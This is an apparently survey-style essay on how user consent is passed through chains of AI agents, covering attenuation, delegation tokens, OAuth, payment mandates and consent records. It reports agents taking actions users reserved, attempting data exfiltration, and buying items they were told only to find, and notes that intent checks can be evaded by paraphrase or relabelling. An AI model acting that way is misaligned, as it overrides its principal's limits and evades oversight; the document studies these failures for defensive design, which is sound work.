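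A flag alone would not have prevented the organizer's problem, since she did allow forwarding and still got a guest she didn't want. The flag doesn't record who may receive the permission or for which part of the job. It does help with Apeiron's question about whether she gave up her right to decide who attends. She seems to have shared that power without losing it, like a director who lets a manager hire staff but can still refuse a candidate. But if the agent stayed within the limits she set, she has little reason to complain about it.

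The most permissive rule is that consent carries over by default as long as the next agent keeps to the original purpose. People who ask for a result usually accept the ordinary means of getting it, just as someone who hires a builder expects an electrician to be involved. Bourgeus (2026), a doctoral thesis in which participants judged short descriptions of situations (vignettes), provides some evidence for this rule. In a study about wearable devices, the purpose of a data use strongly influenced whether people found it appropriate. A study about mobility gives less support to automatic carry-over. People rated individual control highest overall, and found delegation to data intermediaries more appropriate when it served the public interest and when access was time-limited and revocable. Arranging a private meeting is not a public-interest purpose, and a data intermediary is quite different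 from a chain of software agents.

It is also unclear who decides what a purpose includes. In one of Haklidir's scenarios, a resident tells a home robot to "keep the house tidy". The robot delegates the kitchen to a second robot, which works with a third to throw out expired food. Each step can pass for tidying, but most people would not expect a request to tidy to include throwing out their property. Bolinger's publicity test also counts against treating silence as consent here, because there is no established convention that giving an agent a job permits it to bring in outsiders.

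Requiring permission to delegate seems the best default when a new organization would gain access. Consent can reasonably carry over to copies and helpers under the same operator if they act within the original purpose, since extra requests would protect very little. Asking again is worth the interruption when the action is hard to undo or the new party would keep sensitive data.

### Attenuation and the meeting invitation

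Once the organizer allows delegation, a rule has to set how much authority each agent may pass on. One such rule, attenuation, lets an agent pass on only part of the authority it holds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that early proposals converge on this rule, but describes it as a design intuition shared by a few sources, not a settled consensus.

Attenuation can be defined as an intersection of scopes. Let S₀ be the scope that the principal grants to the first agent, and let Rᵢ be what an agent offers at handover i. The next agent then holds

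Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ ∩ Rᵢ

so after n handovers

Sₙ = S₀ ∩ R₁ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

which is always a subset of S₀.

Suppose the organizer wants to invite four colleagues but not Erik, who works in finance. Her agent A delegates to B, and B delegates to C.

| Step | Actions | Guests | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizer grants A | Read free times, propose times, send invitations | Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev | Wednesday 18:00 |
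| A offers B | Read free times, send invitations | Ben, Chloe, Erik | Wednesday 12:00 |
| B holds | Read free times, send invitations | Ben, Chloe | Wednesday 12:00 |
| B offers C | Send invitations, attach documents | Everyone at the company | Friday 18:00 |
| C holds | Send invitations | Ben, Chloe | Wednesday 12:00 |

A adds Erik by mistake and B offers C the whole company, but C still cannot invite him, because he was never in the organizer's scope. C cannot attach documents either. Attenuation guarantees that the chain gives C no power that the organizer did not give A, even if A and B are careless or malicious, provided that something outside the agents computes the intersection.

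The guarantee covers only authority passed down this chain. If C is the company's mail agent and can already invite anyone, it can still invite Erik unless it sets its other permissions aside for this task. Prohibitions, unlike permissions, should combine by union. If the organizer forbids sharing the salary file and A adds a ban on contacting clients, C should be under both bans.

Attenuation does not guarantee that the purpose or meaning of the consent is preserved. Suppose the organizer also told A to invite Ben only after Chloe had confirmed, but A's message to B says only "invite Ben and Chloe to the budget meeting". C then invites Ben before Chloe has confirmed. This is within C's scope, but the organizer didn't agree to it. C could also invite them both to a sales demonstration without exceeding its scope. Adding a purpose field would help only partly, because a program can compare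 two guest lists exactly, but deciding whether a demonstration of budgeting software counts as a budget meeting takes judgement.

The example also shows that attenuation, which corrects an agent that passes on too much consent, can't correct one that passes on too little. The organizer wanted Ana and Dev at the meeting, but A left them out of its offer, and no later agent can put them back.

### Overlaying delegation on existing access rules

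Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add delegation to an organization's existing access rules. They start from relation-based access control, in which a system stores facts such as "Bob is a viewer of this folder" and grants a request if it finds a suitable path through those facts. They distinguish six types of delegation, some of which can be combined.

| Type | What the agent may do |
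|---|---|
| Full | Act for the delegator without constraints |
| Scoped | Use only some of the delegator's actions or resources |
| Conditional | Act only while a condition holds, such as being in a certain region |
| Depth-bounded | Pass authority on through at most K further handovers, with K = 0 forbidding any |
| Temporal | Act only within a set period |
| Group | Act only if enough principals approve, such as two out of three |

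An agent's envelope is the set of resources it may access at a given moment, together with the conditions on that access. In Ibrahim and Li's definition, a resource must meet three requirements to be in the envelope. A user with access to the resource must have delegated authority to the agent, directly or through other agents. The resource must fall within the scope of that delegation, and the agent must have an active session in a part of the organization that covers the resource. In their example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent opens a session in the engineering department. The agent can then view an engineering folder that Bob can view, until the hour is up or the session ends.

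They prove that an agent has a permission only if some human has the same permission, a valid chain leads from that human to the agent, and the agent has a session in a suitable scope. They also prove that the overlay does not change human users' existing permissions.

The theorem is weaker than full attenuation because it limits an agent to what the human could do, not to what each delegator chose to pass on. Suppose Alice can read and edit a repository, and her planning agent brings in a second agent only to read it. The second agent could edit the repository without contradicting the theorem, unless the designer added a restriction to the delegation that prevents it. Ibrahim and Li assume such a restriction in their coding example. They leave the ordering of scopes to the policy designer and list a formal treatment of attenuation as future work.

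In the basic schema, a session records which agent is acting but not for whom. An agent that serves both Alice and Bob could therefore use Alice's delegation to open her document while working for Bob. Giving the agent a separate identity for each user would prevent this. The basic schema also follows delegation links to any depth, so agents can delegate onward unless the designer sets a limit, whereas Haklidir's flag forbids this by default.

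Ibrahim and Li tested the overlay's speed on generated data resembling Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 stored relations, and ran 1,000 operations in each case. The median access check took less than 7 milliseconds even in the largest case, although some slow checks raised the mean to as much as 2.2 times the baseline. The overlay is therefore fast enough to use. They also checked a small sample of decisions by hand, but no experiment shows whether the overlay keeps agents doing real work within what their users meant to allow.

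### The delegation chain calculus

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) tries to protect the purpose of consent as well as its scope. Its setting is US federal agencies, where a citizen's request may pass through agents from several organizations. At each handover, a central service issues a signed token that records the sending and receiving agents, the scope, the intent, the applicable policies, an expiry time and a link to the previous token. The service is ordinary software, not a language model, so text in a message cannot make it widen a scope.

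Patil's delegation chain calculus requires seven properties of a chain:

1. Each scope is a subset of the one before it.
2. Each subtask is consistent with the intent of the original request.
3. Every policy from the original request stays in force, and new ones can only be added.
4. An auditor can trace any action back to the person who started the chain.
5. When the service detects a violation, it revokes the later delegations and so limits further damage.
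6. An agent can call only the operations on its list.
7. An agent can return only the kinds of output on its list.

In Patil's example, a citizen applies for disability benefits, and an intake agent delegates record retrieval to a records agent. The records agent tries to send data to an outside address, but the service blocks the call because it isn't on the list of permitted calls. The agent then makes a permitted query but produces a demographic profile, which the service blocks as a forbidden kind of output.

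The intent check compares each subtask with the original request rather than the previous agent's summary, so its reference point is fixed. But the check is weak because a subtask passes if it contains no suspicious keywords and a language model doesn't classify it as contradicting the request. Patil gives the example "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations", which could describe community support or a sale of data to insurers. An off-the-shelf model rated this and seven other ambiguous descriptions neutral.

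In Patil's test on a purpose-built benchmark, the system stopped all 150 attacks and blocked none of the 366 harmless requests. However, the checks on operations and outputs achieved the same score without the intent check, so the result is not evidence that the system preserves purpose. In a separate test with sophisticated paraphrases, the intent check alone caught only 13% of attacks. Patil also acknowledges designing the attack categories so that the system's checks could catch them. An automated search of 2.7 million states of a formal specification found no violation of the other six properties. This is good evidence for the design, but it does not test how real agents behave.

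Patil says the calculus "does not model consent". The planned extension would add a consent scope to each token, specifying which records the citizen authorized for which purpose. Like authority, this scope would narrow along the chain. Intersecting lists of records should be easy, but intersecting purposes will run into the same ambiguity as the intent check. Authority and consent come from different people, since the agency authorizes its agents and the citizen consents to the use of her records. An agent would need to stay within both scopes, and the agency should not be able to widen the scope of the citizen's consent.

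### How much meaning survives a handover

A simple calculation shows why small losses matter. As an illustration, suppose each handover preserves the principal's meaning with a probability of 95%, and errors are independent. After four handovers, the probability that the meaning is still intact is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

so about one chain in five would go wrong somewhere. The 95% is an assumption and not a measurement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation with an assumed loss of 3% per handover, which gives a loss of about 14% over five agents and 26% over ten. It recommends attenuation because the loss then cannot exceed the scope of the first grant. That limits the damage, but the premature invitation to Ben was within the first grant too.

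*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overstep a user's limits when nobody is attacking the agents. In each of its 600 office tasks, the user asks for some preparation and reserves other actions for approval. For example, agents may check supplier payments and draft a batch, but may not issue any payment. A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. When supervising agents divided the work among others, the rate was 2.7% with one level of supervision and 19.8% with three.

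This rise is steeper than the simple formula would give, since an independent 2.7% risk at each level would produce about 8% over three levels. The deeper hierarchies also had more agents and handovers, so depth may not be the only cause. Networks of agents without a supervisor overstepped in less than 1% of tasks, but they completed only 86% of tasks, compared with 97% for the hierarchies. A single loss rate per handover therefore probably wouldn't describe real systems well.

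Xu and colleagues also compared two defences. One checks every pending action against the user's original request, and the other carries a narrowing policy along the chain, as attenuation requires. Checking against the request reduced unauthorized actions in all six model configurations and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. Carrying the policy blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that the tasks required and lowered completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. A likely explanation is that agents passed on too little permission and nobody could restore it, the same problem that left Ana and Dev without their invitations. A better implementation of attenuation might do less harm. Even so, these results are a strong reason to give every agent, or a checker that monitors it, access to the principal's original words.

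The same experiments give some support to the strict view that it matters which agent receives consent. A team with a strong lead agent and weaker agents below it took reserved actions in 12.5% of tasks, compared with 0.6% for a team made up only of the strong model. A user with good reason to trust the first agent may have much less reason to trust the agents it recruits.

A handover can weaken a restriction even when it mentions it. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the permissions fixed and varied only the message to the next agent. In one example, a reviewing agent correctly notes that a document needs security approval before anyone shares it. The handover mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that can wait, and the next agent asks to send the document.

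When the handover left the problem for someone else to resolve later, the restriction lost its force in 76.7% of cases, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. Compressing the message over several simulated handovers weakened the restriction in 97.2% of cases, but the next agent chose a forbidden action less often, in 31.9%. Sun and colleagues designed these messages to put restrictions under pressure, so the figures do not show how often these failures occur in ordinary use.

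They repaired damaged handovers by restoring four pieces of information: that the agent must stop, which condition is unmet, who can resolve it, and what the agent may do meanwhile. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, adding only the instruction to stop also reduced them to zero, while adding only the unmet condition left them at 73.4%. "Chloe has not confirmed yet" would therefore be a poor way to pass on the organizer's condition. A better version is "Do not invite Ben until Chloe confirms; only the organizer can change this; until then, wait."

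Agents also lose track of where a permission came from, which makes it hard to check later. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) reports that agents in multi-agent workflows kept a complete record of the source in only 178 of 840 test runs.

### Consent chain degradation and CoRVE

Haklidir calls this gradual loss consent chain degradation, and is mainly concerned with robots. The term covers losses in how specific a consent is, whether it is still valid and whether it fits the circumstances. Haklidir writes the consent after handover i as

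Cᵢ = fᵢ(Cᵢ₋₁, δᵢ, εᵢ)

where δ is the gap between what one agent meant and what the next one understood, and ε is any change in circumstances since the person consented. Haklidir intends the equation as notation for thinking about the problem and not as something to compute.

The proposed remedy is CoRVE, the Consent Runtime Verification Framework for Embodied Agents, which has three layers. The first turns what a person says or does into a six-part record:

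C = ⟨H, A, S, T, E, P⟩

The parts are the person consenting (H), the permitted types of action (A), the permitted places or parts of the body (S), the time window (T), any exclusions (E) and the delegation flag (P), which is 0 by default.

The second layer records every handover and measures "scope creep":

scope creep = 1 − |Cₙ ∩ S₀| / |Cₙ|

S₀ is the whole original scope, and both sets contain combinations of action, place and time. If the last robot treats ten combinations as permitted but the person agreed to only eight of them, scope creep is 0.2. Under perfect attenuation, scope creep is always zero, so any higher value is a sign that an agent has passed on too much.

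The third layer rates how irreversible an action is, from 0 to 1. People can fully undo an action rated below 0.3, such as a robot moving a cup. They can partly undo one rated from 0.3 up to 0.7, and cannot undo one rated 0.7 or higher. Surgical incisions and throwing things away are in this last tier, and CoRVE always requires the person's direct consent for them.

For other actions, CoRVE combines four risks into a severity score:

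Γ = α·irreversibility + β·time elapsed + γ·chain length + λ·ambiguity

Each risk runs from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system asks again. In Haklidir's example, a patient agrees that a robot nurse may help with "daily care". The nurse delegates delivery of the medication to a pharmacy robot, which delegates its administration to a bedside robot. Haklidir gives irreversibility a weight of 0.4 and the other three risks 0.2 each. Irreversibility contributes 0.24 to the score, time elapsed 0.075, chain length 0.12 and ambiguity 0.06. The total of 0.495 is above the threshold of 0.45, so the system asks the patient. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the system goes ahead without asking.

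The score is less decisive than it looks. The patient gave the medication consent three hours earlier, out of a maximum of eight. If the patient had given it one hour earlier, the score would be 0.445 and the bedside robot could proceed, even though "daily care" would be just as vague. With the same weights, if the first robot immediately takes a completely irreversible action under perfectly clear consent, the score is only 0.44, so the score alone would allow it. The separate rule for irreversible actions is therefore essential.

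The consent record should also have settled the example before anyone calculated a score. Giving medication was not among the permitted actions, and nothing in the story suggests that the patient turned on the delegation flag. If the flag is off, the chain should stop at the first handover, even for the pillow, and a low score should not override that.

The six-part record also has no field for the receiver or the purpose, both of which Apeiron and colleagues include. In Haklidir's factory scenario, the system detects that a second robot is outside the set of agents the worker consented to, but the record has nowhere to store that set. Adding both fields would be easy, and the receiver field would let a giver allow delegation to only certain agents.

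Nobody has built or tested CoRVE. Haklidir describes the notation as conceptual scaffolding and says choosing the weights and threshold will take empirical work. Regulators, clinicians and operators could help set the first weights, and data from robots in use could refine them. Haklidir outlines a separate plan for validating the framework, starting with laboratory studies and moving on to simulations and user studies.

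### When nobody can undo the action

Haklidir argues that physical robots make these problems more serious because many of their actions are permanent. A hospital cannot undo an incision the way the organizer can cancel a mistaken invitation and apologize. Since a later correction helps much less, the consent has to be right before the robot acts. Delegation makes this harder because hours may pass between the patient's agreement and the action, and the bedside robot cannot access the conversation in which she agreed or the preferences she stated.

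Software agents can take irreversible actions too. Of the 1,915 reserved actions in the tasks by Xu and colleagues, 99% were irreversible, and none involved a robot. A payment may be impossible to recover, and the disclosure of a confidential message cannot be undone once someone has read it. The requirement for fresh consent should therefore depend on an action's effect, whether or not a robot performs it. Robots add the possibility of injury, often with little time to intervene, and can affect anyone nearby. In the factory scenario, a worker agrees to share a workspace with one robot, which then gets another to reroute materials and change the layout around the worker.

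Deciding which actions are irreversible is also difficult. Haklidir says that nobody can recover medication once a robot has administered it, yet places non-critical medication in the partly reversible tier, where the decision to ask depends on the severity score. A tablet that is harmless to most patients may be dangerous to one with an allergy. The rating therefore has to account for the patient as well as the type of action, but the robot at the end of the chain may know very little about the patient.

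## Carrying consent in tokens and records

A limit on what an agent may do is only useful if the service at the end of the chain can check it. A shop that receives an order from an agent has never dealt with the agent's principal and did not see her instructions, so it has to decide whether to accept the order based on what the agent presents. Today that is usually an access token, a piece of data that the shop accepts as evidence that someone allowed the request.

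Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money can anyone prove you authorised it* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop records an order from the user's account, the agent company records the instruction not to buy, and the payment service records the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

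### How a service learns that software acts for someone

Most such tokens come from OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one service access to her account at another without handing over her password. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, use the example of an online calendar that wants to read a traveller's itinerary from an airline. In the most common version of OAuth, the exchange goes like this:

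1. The calendar sends the traveller's browser to an authorization server, with a list of the permissions it wants. OAuth calls these scopes.
2. The traveller logs in there, and a screen asks whether she allows those scopes.
3. If she agrees, the server sends the calendar a short-lived code through her browser.
4. The calendar exchanges the code for an access token. It often gets a refresh token too, which it can use to obtain new access tokens later.
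5. The calendar presents the access token with each request. The airline checks that the token is genuine and current and that its scopes cover the request, and then returns the itinerary.

An agent can take the calendar's place without changing these steps. The traveller doesn't need to be present when the agent uses the token, since continued access in the user's absence was one of the main requirements behind OAuth.

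An OAuth scope describes only part of what a user consented to. It is usually a short label, such as "read itineraries" or "place orders", that names a type of action and perhaps a type of resource. The token adds an account, a client and an expiry time. It normally doesn't record the purpose, the current task or the user's latest instruction. If Nina connected the agent to her shop account weeks ago and allowed it to place orders, its token still works after she tells it not to buy.

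Prohibitions are especially easy to lose. OAuth limits an agent by withholding scopes, so "do not buy" takes effect only if the agent has no token that permits orders. If the agent already has an older, broader approval, the ban needs its own record, and the shop has to see that record.

*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) describes OAuth scopes as "discrete, static, and binary". That is fair for the usual scope labels but too harsh for OAuth as a whole. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a client ask for permission to make one payment of a certain amount to a certain shop. Another, Token Exchange, can record both the person an agent acts for and the agent using the token. Bucci and Lu rate both extensions as highly mature in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops identity standards. They add that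 organizations still don't agree on what many of the fields mean.

Duchamps (2026), in *AI Agents Need a New Trust Model*, sees three mismatches between OAuth and agents. Tokens are short-lived, but a task may take days. OAuth users approve particular resources, but an agent's user states only a goal. And the agent decides which data it needs as it works. The first mismatch is that tokens expire too soon, whereas in the shirt problem an approval lasted too long. OAuth can have both problems because each access token expires quickly while the refresh token keeps the original approval alive. It lacks a permission that lasts exactly as long as the task.

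Duchamps proposes that the user sign a statement of her constraints and that every agent add a signed block when it passes the task on. The last agent would present the whole chain to the authorization server, which would check the signatures, apply fixed rules, and then have a language model judge whether the request fits the user's intent. The proposal has no test results, and its final check may be as easy to get past as Patil's intent check.

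### Adding the agent to the token

South and colleagues keep OAuth and add information about the agent. They want a service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person granted the permissions it is using. Three tokens carry this information:

- The ID token identifies the user. It already exists in OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that handles logins.
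- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token authorizes that agent to act for that user. The user signs it, and it contains references to the other two tokens, any limits on the agent's authority, and an expiry time or an address for checking whether she has revoked it.

One of their examples shows why a service might benefit from information about an agent's limitations. A doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal gives it a patient's full record, including a video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it recommends a diagnosis without considering the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end. If the portal had read an agent-ID token, it could have asked a human to review the video.

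In the shirt case, the delegation token could allow the agent to search but not order. That would help only if the shop rejected any agent that presented the old access token without a delegation token. A shop has little reason to turn away orders that look valid, so getting shops to adopt this check may be harder than the cryptography.

Somebody also has to turn Nina's sentence into limits that a computer can enforce. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as drafting a report, from limits on resources, such as folders and accounts. They recommend relying mainly on resource limits, because ordinary software can enforce these reliably even when someone has tricked the agent. In their example, a user says that an agent may read and write the directories about "projectAlpha" but may not open financial folders. A language model translates this into a policy that lists the projectAlpha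 resources and excludes a folder called "financials2023". The user then reviews the policy, corrects it if necessary and approves it.

The user's review may catch few problems. If a projectAlpha directory contains a spreadsheet of salaries, the policy lets the agent open it, because the user mentioned folders when she was probably thinking of the information in them. She would notice the problem only if she remembered the spreadsheet. South and colleagues accept that users may miss subtle translation errors, that longer policies are harder to check, and that policies go out of date as new resources appear. Resource limits also don't suit the shirt purchase well, since an agent may search and buy on the same website with the same account.

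The same method can extend to a second agent. A project-management agent asks an accounting agent for data and forwards the user's limits in plain language. The accounting agent replies with its structured interpretation of those limits, such as read-only access to two columns of a 2025 transactions dataset, and either the user or the project-management agent approves it. If the project-management agent approves it, no person has reviewed how the accounting agent interpreted the user's words.

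South and colleagues report no implementation or tests. They call combining these parts relatively straightforward but leave the reliability of the translation to future work. They also acknowledge that building on OpenID Connect may require users to sign in separately for each service and could let the identity provider track what users' agents do across all of them.

### Recording what an agent agreed to

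Kadaboina's system, *Anumati* (a Sanskrit word for consent), deals with consent in the other direction, where an agent accepts the terms of another company's service by calling it. The agent accepts them on its principal's behalf, and the resulting contract may bind her. *Anumati* records how the agent understood the terms and whether it took them into account. It has a field that identifies the principal but records nothing about what she allowed.

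The idea came from a system that Kadaboina once built to log which version of a company's terms each customer had accepted. The median customer spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. The log proved acceptance precisely, but it was no evidence that anyone had understood the terms or kept to them. An agent can at least process every clause, so Kadaboina proposes three kinds of record:

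- A policy document contains the service's terms in machine-readable form. It has a version number, a list of clauses, and a hash, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone edits it.
- A consent record contains the calling agent's response to one version. The agent must state for every clause whether it understands it and whether it disputes it. If it accepts only some clauses, the service blocks the functions that the disputed ones govern.
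- An adherence event covers one attempted action. It cites the clause that the agent considered, its decision to permit, deny or escalate, and its reasoning in plain language.

Each consent record refers to the one before it, and the parties may add records but not delete or replace them. The adherence events form a second chain of this kind, and each event also refers to a consent record. An investigator can therefore trace an action back to the clause and the version of the terms that applied.

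The chain is append-only by rule, but the service keeps the authoritative copy and could alter it. A digital signature shows who issued a record and whether anyone has changed it since, but signatures are optional in Anumati, and the reference code cannot check them yet. Even signatures would not expose two parties who rewrote the chain together, so Kadaboina suggests that parties who need more protection store hashes in an outside ledger.

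An agent's operator may also replace its model overnight, in which case the software that accepted the terms is no longer the software that acts on them. Each consent record therefore includes a fingerprint, a hash of the agent's model name, its tools and settings such as its standing instructions. Three changes require renewed consent:

| Change | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| The service publishes a new policy | Compare the versions and consent again |
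| The agent's fingerprint changes | Evaluate every clause again |
| The agent starts to act for a different person | Give full consent again for the new principal |

The agent reports its own fingerprint, and the service cannot verify it. A hash also shows that something changed but not whether the change matters, so correcting a typo in the instructions has the same effect as installing a new model. Kadaboina's proposal is also inconsistent, because its formal model blocks every call after the fingerprint changes, yet services may choose a setting under which only a new policy ends the consent. The demonstration used that setting.

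Anumati is more developed than most of these designs. Kadaboina wrote Python code with 35 unit tests and checked nine properties of a small formal model without finding a violation. Validating a chain of 20 consent records took about 0.4 milliseconds, compared with 20 to 100 milliseconds for a typical call to a remote agent. The 0.4 milliseconds excludes signature checks and the network traffic the records create.

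In the demonstration, a marketing agent accepts the terms of a data-analysis agent, which prohibit combining session data to profile people's behaviour. The marketing agent's own check then denies a call labelled "behavioural profiling" and allows one labelled "statistical analysis". The caller supplies these labels, so an agent that described profiling as statistics would pass the check. The resulting record proves only that an agent wrote down a decision and a reason, though Kadaboina calls it "proof of adherence". Kadaboina concedes that the design assumes good faith, but argues that an agent that broke a prohibition it had acknowledged would at least leave clearer evidence against itself.

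The same structure might be more valuable if the user wrote the policy. If Nina's limits replaced the service's terms, every agent in the chain would have to record how it understood "do not buy" before starting, and an agent that skipped the clause would leave an incomplete record.

### A consent step for Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol, originally from Google, that lets one agent find another, learn what it can do and send it a task. It uses standard methods such as OAuth to establish who may call whom. A proposed extension would add a task state called USER_CONSENT_REQUIRED, in which the task would stop until the user expressly agreed to a sensitive step, such as a payment or the release of personal data. A2A already has a state for tasks that need more input, but that input can be any missing detail.

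The proposal also calls for short-lived tokens with narrow scopes, and for users to send card numbers and identity documents directly to the service so that the agents never handle them. Its designers have published sample code. Their tests measure whether hostile instructions can extract sensitive data, not whether people understand what they approve.

This step could have stopped the shirt purchase, as long as the question reached Nina. The agent buying the shirt would normally send its question to the agent that gave it the task, and that agent could answer without telling her. The extension therefore needs a reply that only the person can produce, such as a signature from her phone. The proposal also lets a single approval cover a series of transactions for a limited time. This would spare people some interruptions, but it brings back the problem of deciding which transactions the approval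 covers.

### Payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) comes closest to a record of what the user approved. In April 2026, Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets authentication standards (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*).

Version 0.2 of AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol* specification defines two signed documents. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits that a later purchase must meet, and a closed one applies to a single finished checkout.

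If the user is present, the shop signs the checkout, and the agent passes it to a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control. The user sees the exact purchase there and signs the closed mandates. If she will be absent, she signs open mandates in advance that name the agent's cryptographic key. The agent later assembles a checkout and signs the closed mandates itself. The shop and the payment companies then use ordinary code to check the purchase against her limits, and return signed receipts. Each closed mandate contains a hash of the checkout, so nobody can swap the goods afterwards.

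Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes a companion system from Mastercard and Google called Verifiable Intent. It packages evidence of what the user authorized. Banks, payment networks and shops can check that evidence without relying on any one company's logs, and each sees only the part it needs.

According to AP2, the verified mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user and every other party saw. The specification doesn't cover how to resolve a dispute, how long companies must keep the evidence, how anyone retrieves it, or how one shopping agent would transfer a mandate to another. Stuff points out that AP2 does not decide who bears the loss. A reprint in Fortune, *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), goes further in its headline, calling the protocol "no help when it buys something you didn't approve".

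The headline is too harsh for the simplest case, in which the shop accepts agents' orders only with a valid mandate. If Nina never signed one, the purchase should fail. But if the shop also accepts an old OAuth token and a stored card, AP2 cannot prevent a purchase made with them, because that purchase doesn't go through AP2.

The criticism is much stronger when a mandate exists but was signed for a different task. Suppose Nina needed socks on Monday and signed an open mandate for any clothing under $30, but the agent found none. On Tuesday she asks it to find a shirt but not buy it, and the agent buys one under Monday's mandate. A shirt is clothing and the price is below the limit, so every check passes and the evidence supports the shop. AP2 recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which makes this less likely, but a mandate that is still valid would not show that Nina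 later told the agent not to buy.

The signature may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because verifiers may rely on a list of trusted agent companies instead of the user's own credential. The evidence that Nina approved a purchase would then come from the company whose agent made the purchase.

Google Cloud describes a different dispute, in which a user wants teal shoes but approves a screen that shows blue ones. It holds the user responsible because she signed for what the screen showed. That may be a sensible way to assign the loss, and it protects honest shops. But the signature doesn't prove that she looked at the colour, so Singh's attention criterion may still not be met.

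### One purchase through two agents

Suppose Nina gives the shirt instruction to her assistant, which hands the search to a shopping agent run by another company with only the message "find a shirt for less than $30". Weeks earlier, Nina had allowed the shopping agent to place orders from her shop account, and it now buys a shirt for $27. If every design above were in use, the parties to a dispute could draw on the following records.

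| Record | What it would prove | What it would leave open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's log | Nina said not to buy | Whether the ban reached anyone else | In use |
| Message between the agents | The assistant left out the ban | Whether Nina had allowed purchases in some other way | In use |
| OAuth approval and token | Nina once let the shopping agent place orders | Whether she wanted this order | In wide use |
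| Delegation token from South and colleagues | Which agent Nina authorized, and within what limits | Whether the limits match her words | Proposal, no reported tests |
| Kadaboina's consent and adherence records | Which of the shop's terms the shopping agent accepted, and its stated reasons | What Nina agreed to | Code, timings and a demonstration |
| A2A consent step | Whether the task paused before the order | Whether Nina saw the question | Proposal with sample code |
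| AP2 mandates and receipts | What was in the checkout, and which signed limits it met | Whether those limits were meant for this task | Specification and reference code |
| Payment record | Nina's account paid $27 | Whether she authorized it | In use |

Together, the records would show that the assistant dropped the ban and that the shopping agent bought something when its task was only to search. The shop followed a valid approval. But three or four companies hold these records, and each may use different identifiers for Nina and the agents, so an investigator might not be able to tell that the records concern the same job.

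Stuff suggests attaching a random task reference to every request and having each company store that reference. The reference gives no authority by itself. The assistant's company would tie it to a signed record of the limits Nina had approved, such as 15 minutes of searching, no purchase, and no giving another agent authority to buy. The shop would check that record before accepting an order, so it would refuse this one. Since the reference also links Nina's activity across companies, it should be short-lived and visible only to those involved in the task.

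Nobody has reported building this, and it may take a while. The US standards agency NIST is working on agent identity and permission, but it proposes to start with agents inside organizations and leave consumer agents for later.

### When the record differs from what the person meant

All of these records could be genuine and still misstate what Nina wanted. Bucci and Lu describe a persistent gap between what a person understands they are authorizing and how a technical system represents it. A credential may list a class of permitted actions without the conditions and purposes attached to them. Their report is an early draft with no measurements, but the claim is easy to test on a small example.

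Suppose Nina does want a shirt this time and tells the agent to buy one for less than $30. It finds one for $27 plus $6 for delivery, but Nina meant less than $30 including delivery.

An ordinary OAuth scope would allow the order, because "place orders" sets no price limit. In the design by South and colleagues, a language model might translate her sentence as "maximum item price: $30", and Nina might approve that without thinking about delivery. An open mandate under AP2 could contain the same limit. The shop's software would compare $27 with $30 and accept the order, and all the signatures and hashes would be valid.

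The error occurred before anyone signed anything, so the cryptography preserved it. The signed record also leaves Nina worse off in a dispute, because the shop can produce a limit she signed and an order that complied with it. Kadaboina's records have a similar weakness on the service's side, because a language model interprets the clauses in the demonstration and could interpret them differently from one run to the next. Kadaboina recommends a deterministic method for real use, which would make the interpretation consistent but not necessarily correct.

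The gap can widen when authority moves between companies. Bucci and Lu warn that two organizations may read the same permission differently and nobody may notice until someone disputes an action. If Nina asks for a refundable shirt, one shop may take that to mean she can get her money back, while another may offer only store credit. AP2 reduces this risk by requiring a defined evaluation method for each new type of limit. Two shops should then reach the same answer, but the method still has to match what Nina means by "refundable".

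Keeping Nina's original words next to the structured limits, as Stuff recommends, would let an investigator find the mistake afterwards. Version 0.1 of AP2 had a similar field for the agent's own account of what it thought the user had asked for. Asking Nina about a borderline case would probably be a better way to catch the error before the purchase than showing her the policy. "Is $27 plus $6 delivery all right?" exposes the disagreement in a way that "maximum item price: $30" does not. None of these designs requires such a question, and one would be harder to write for an instruction like "something smart enough for an interview", where the software may not know which cases are borderline.

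## Predicting what a user would allow

Asking Nina a question such as "Is $27 plus $6 delivery all right?" can catch a mistake, but she would soon tire of an agent that asked one before every step. After she has answered a few dozen, software may be able to predict her next answer. Several research groups have measured how often such predictions match people's own choices. Their results help determine how many questions an agent can skip, but not whether a correct prediction gives it permission.

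### Phone permissions in 2017

Phones had this problem before agents did. From version 6, Android prompted the user the first time an app requested a type of sensitive data, such as her location, and applied her answer to all of the app's later requests for that data. A user who shared her location to find a restaurant might then also be sharing it for advertising.

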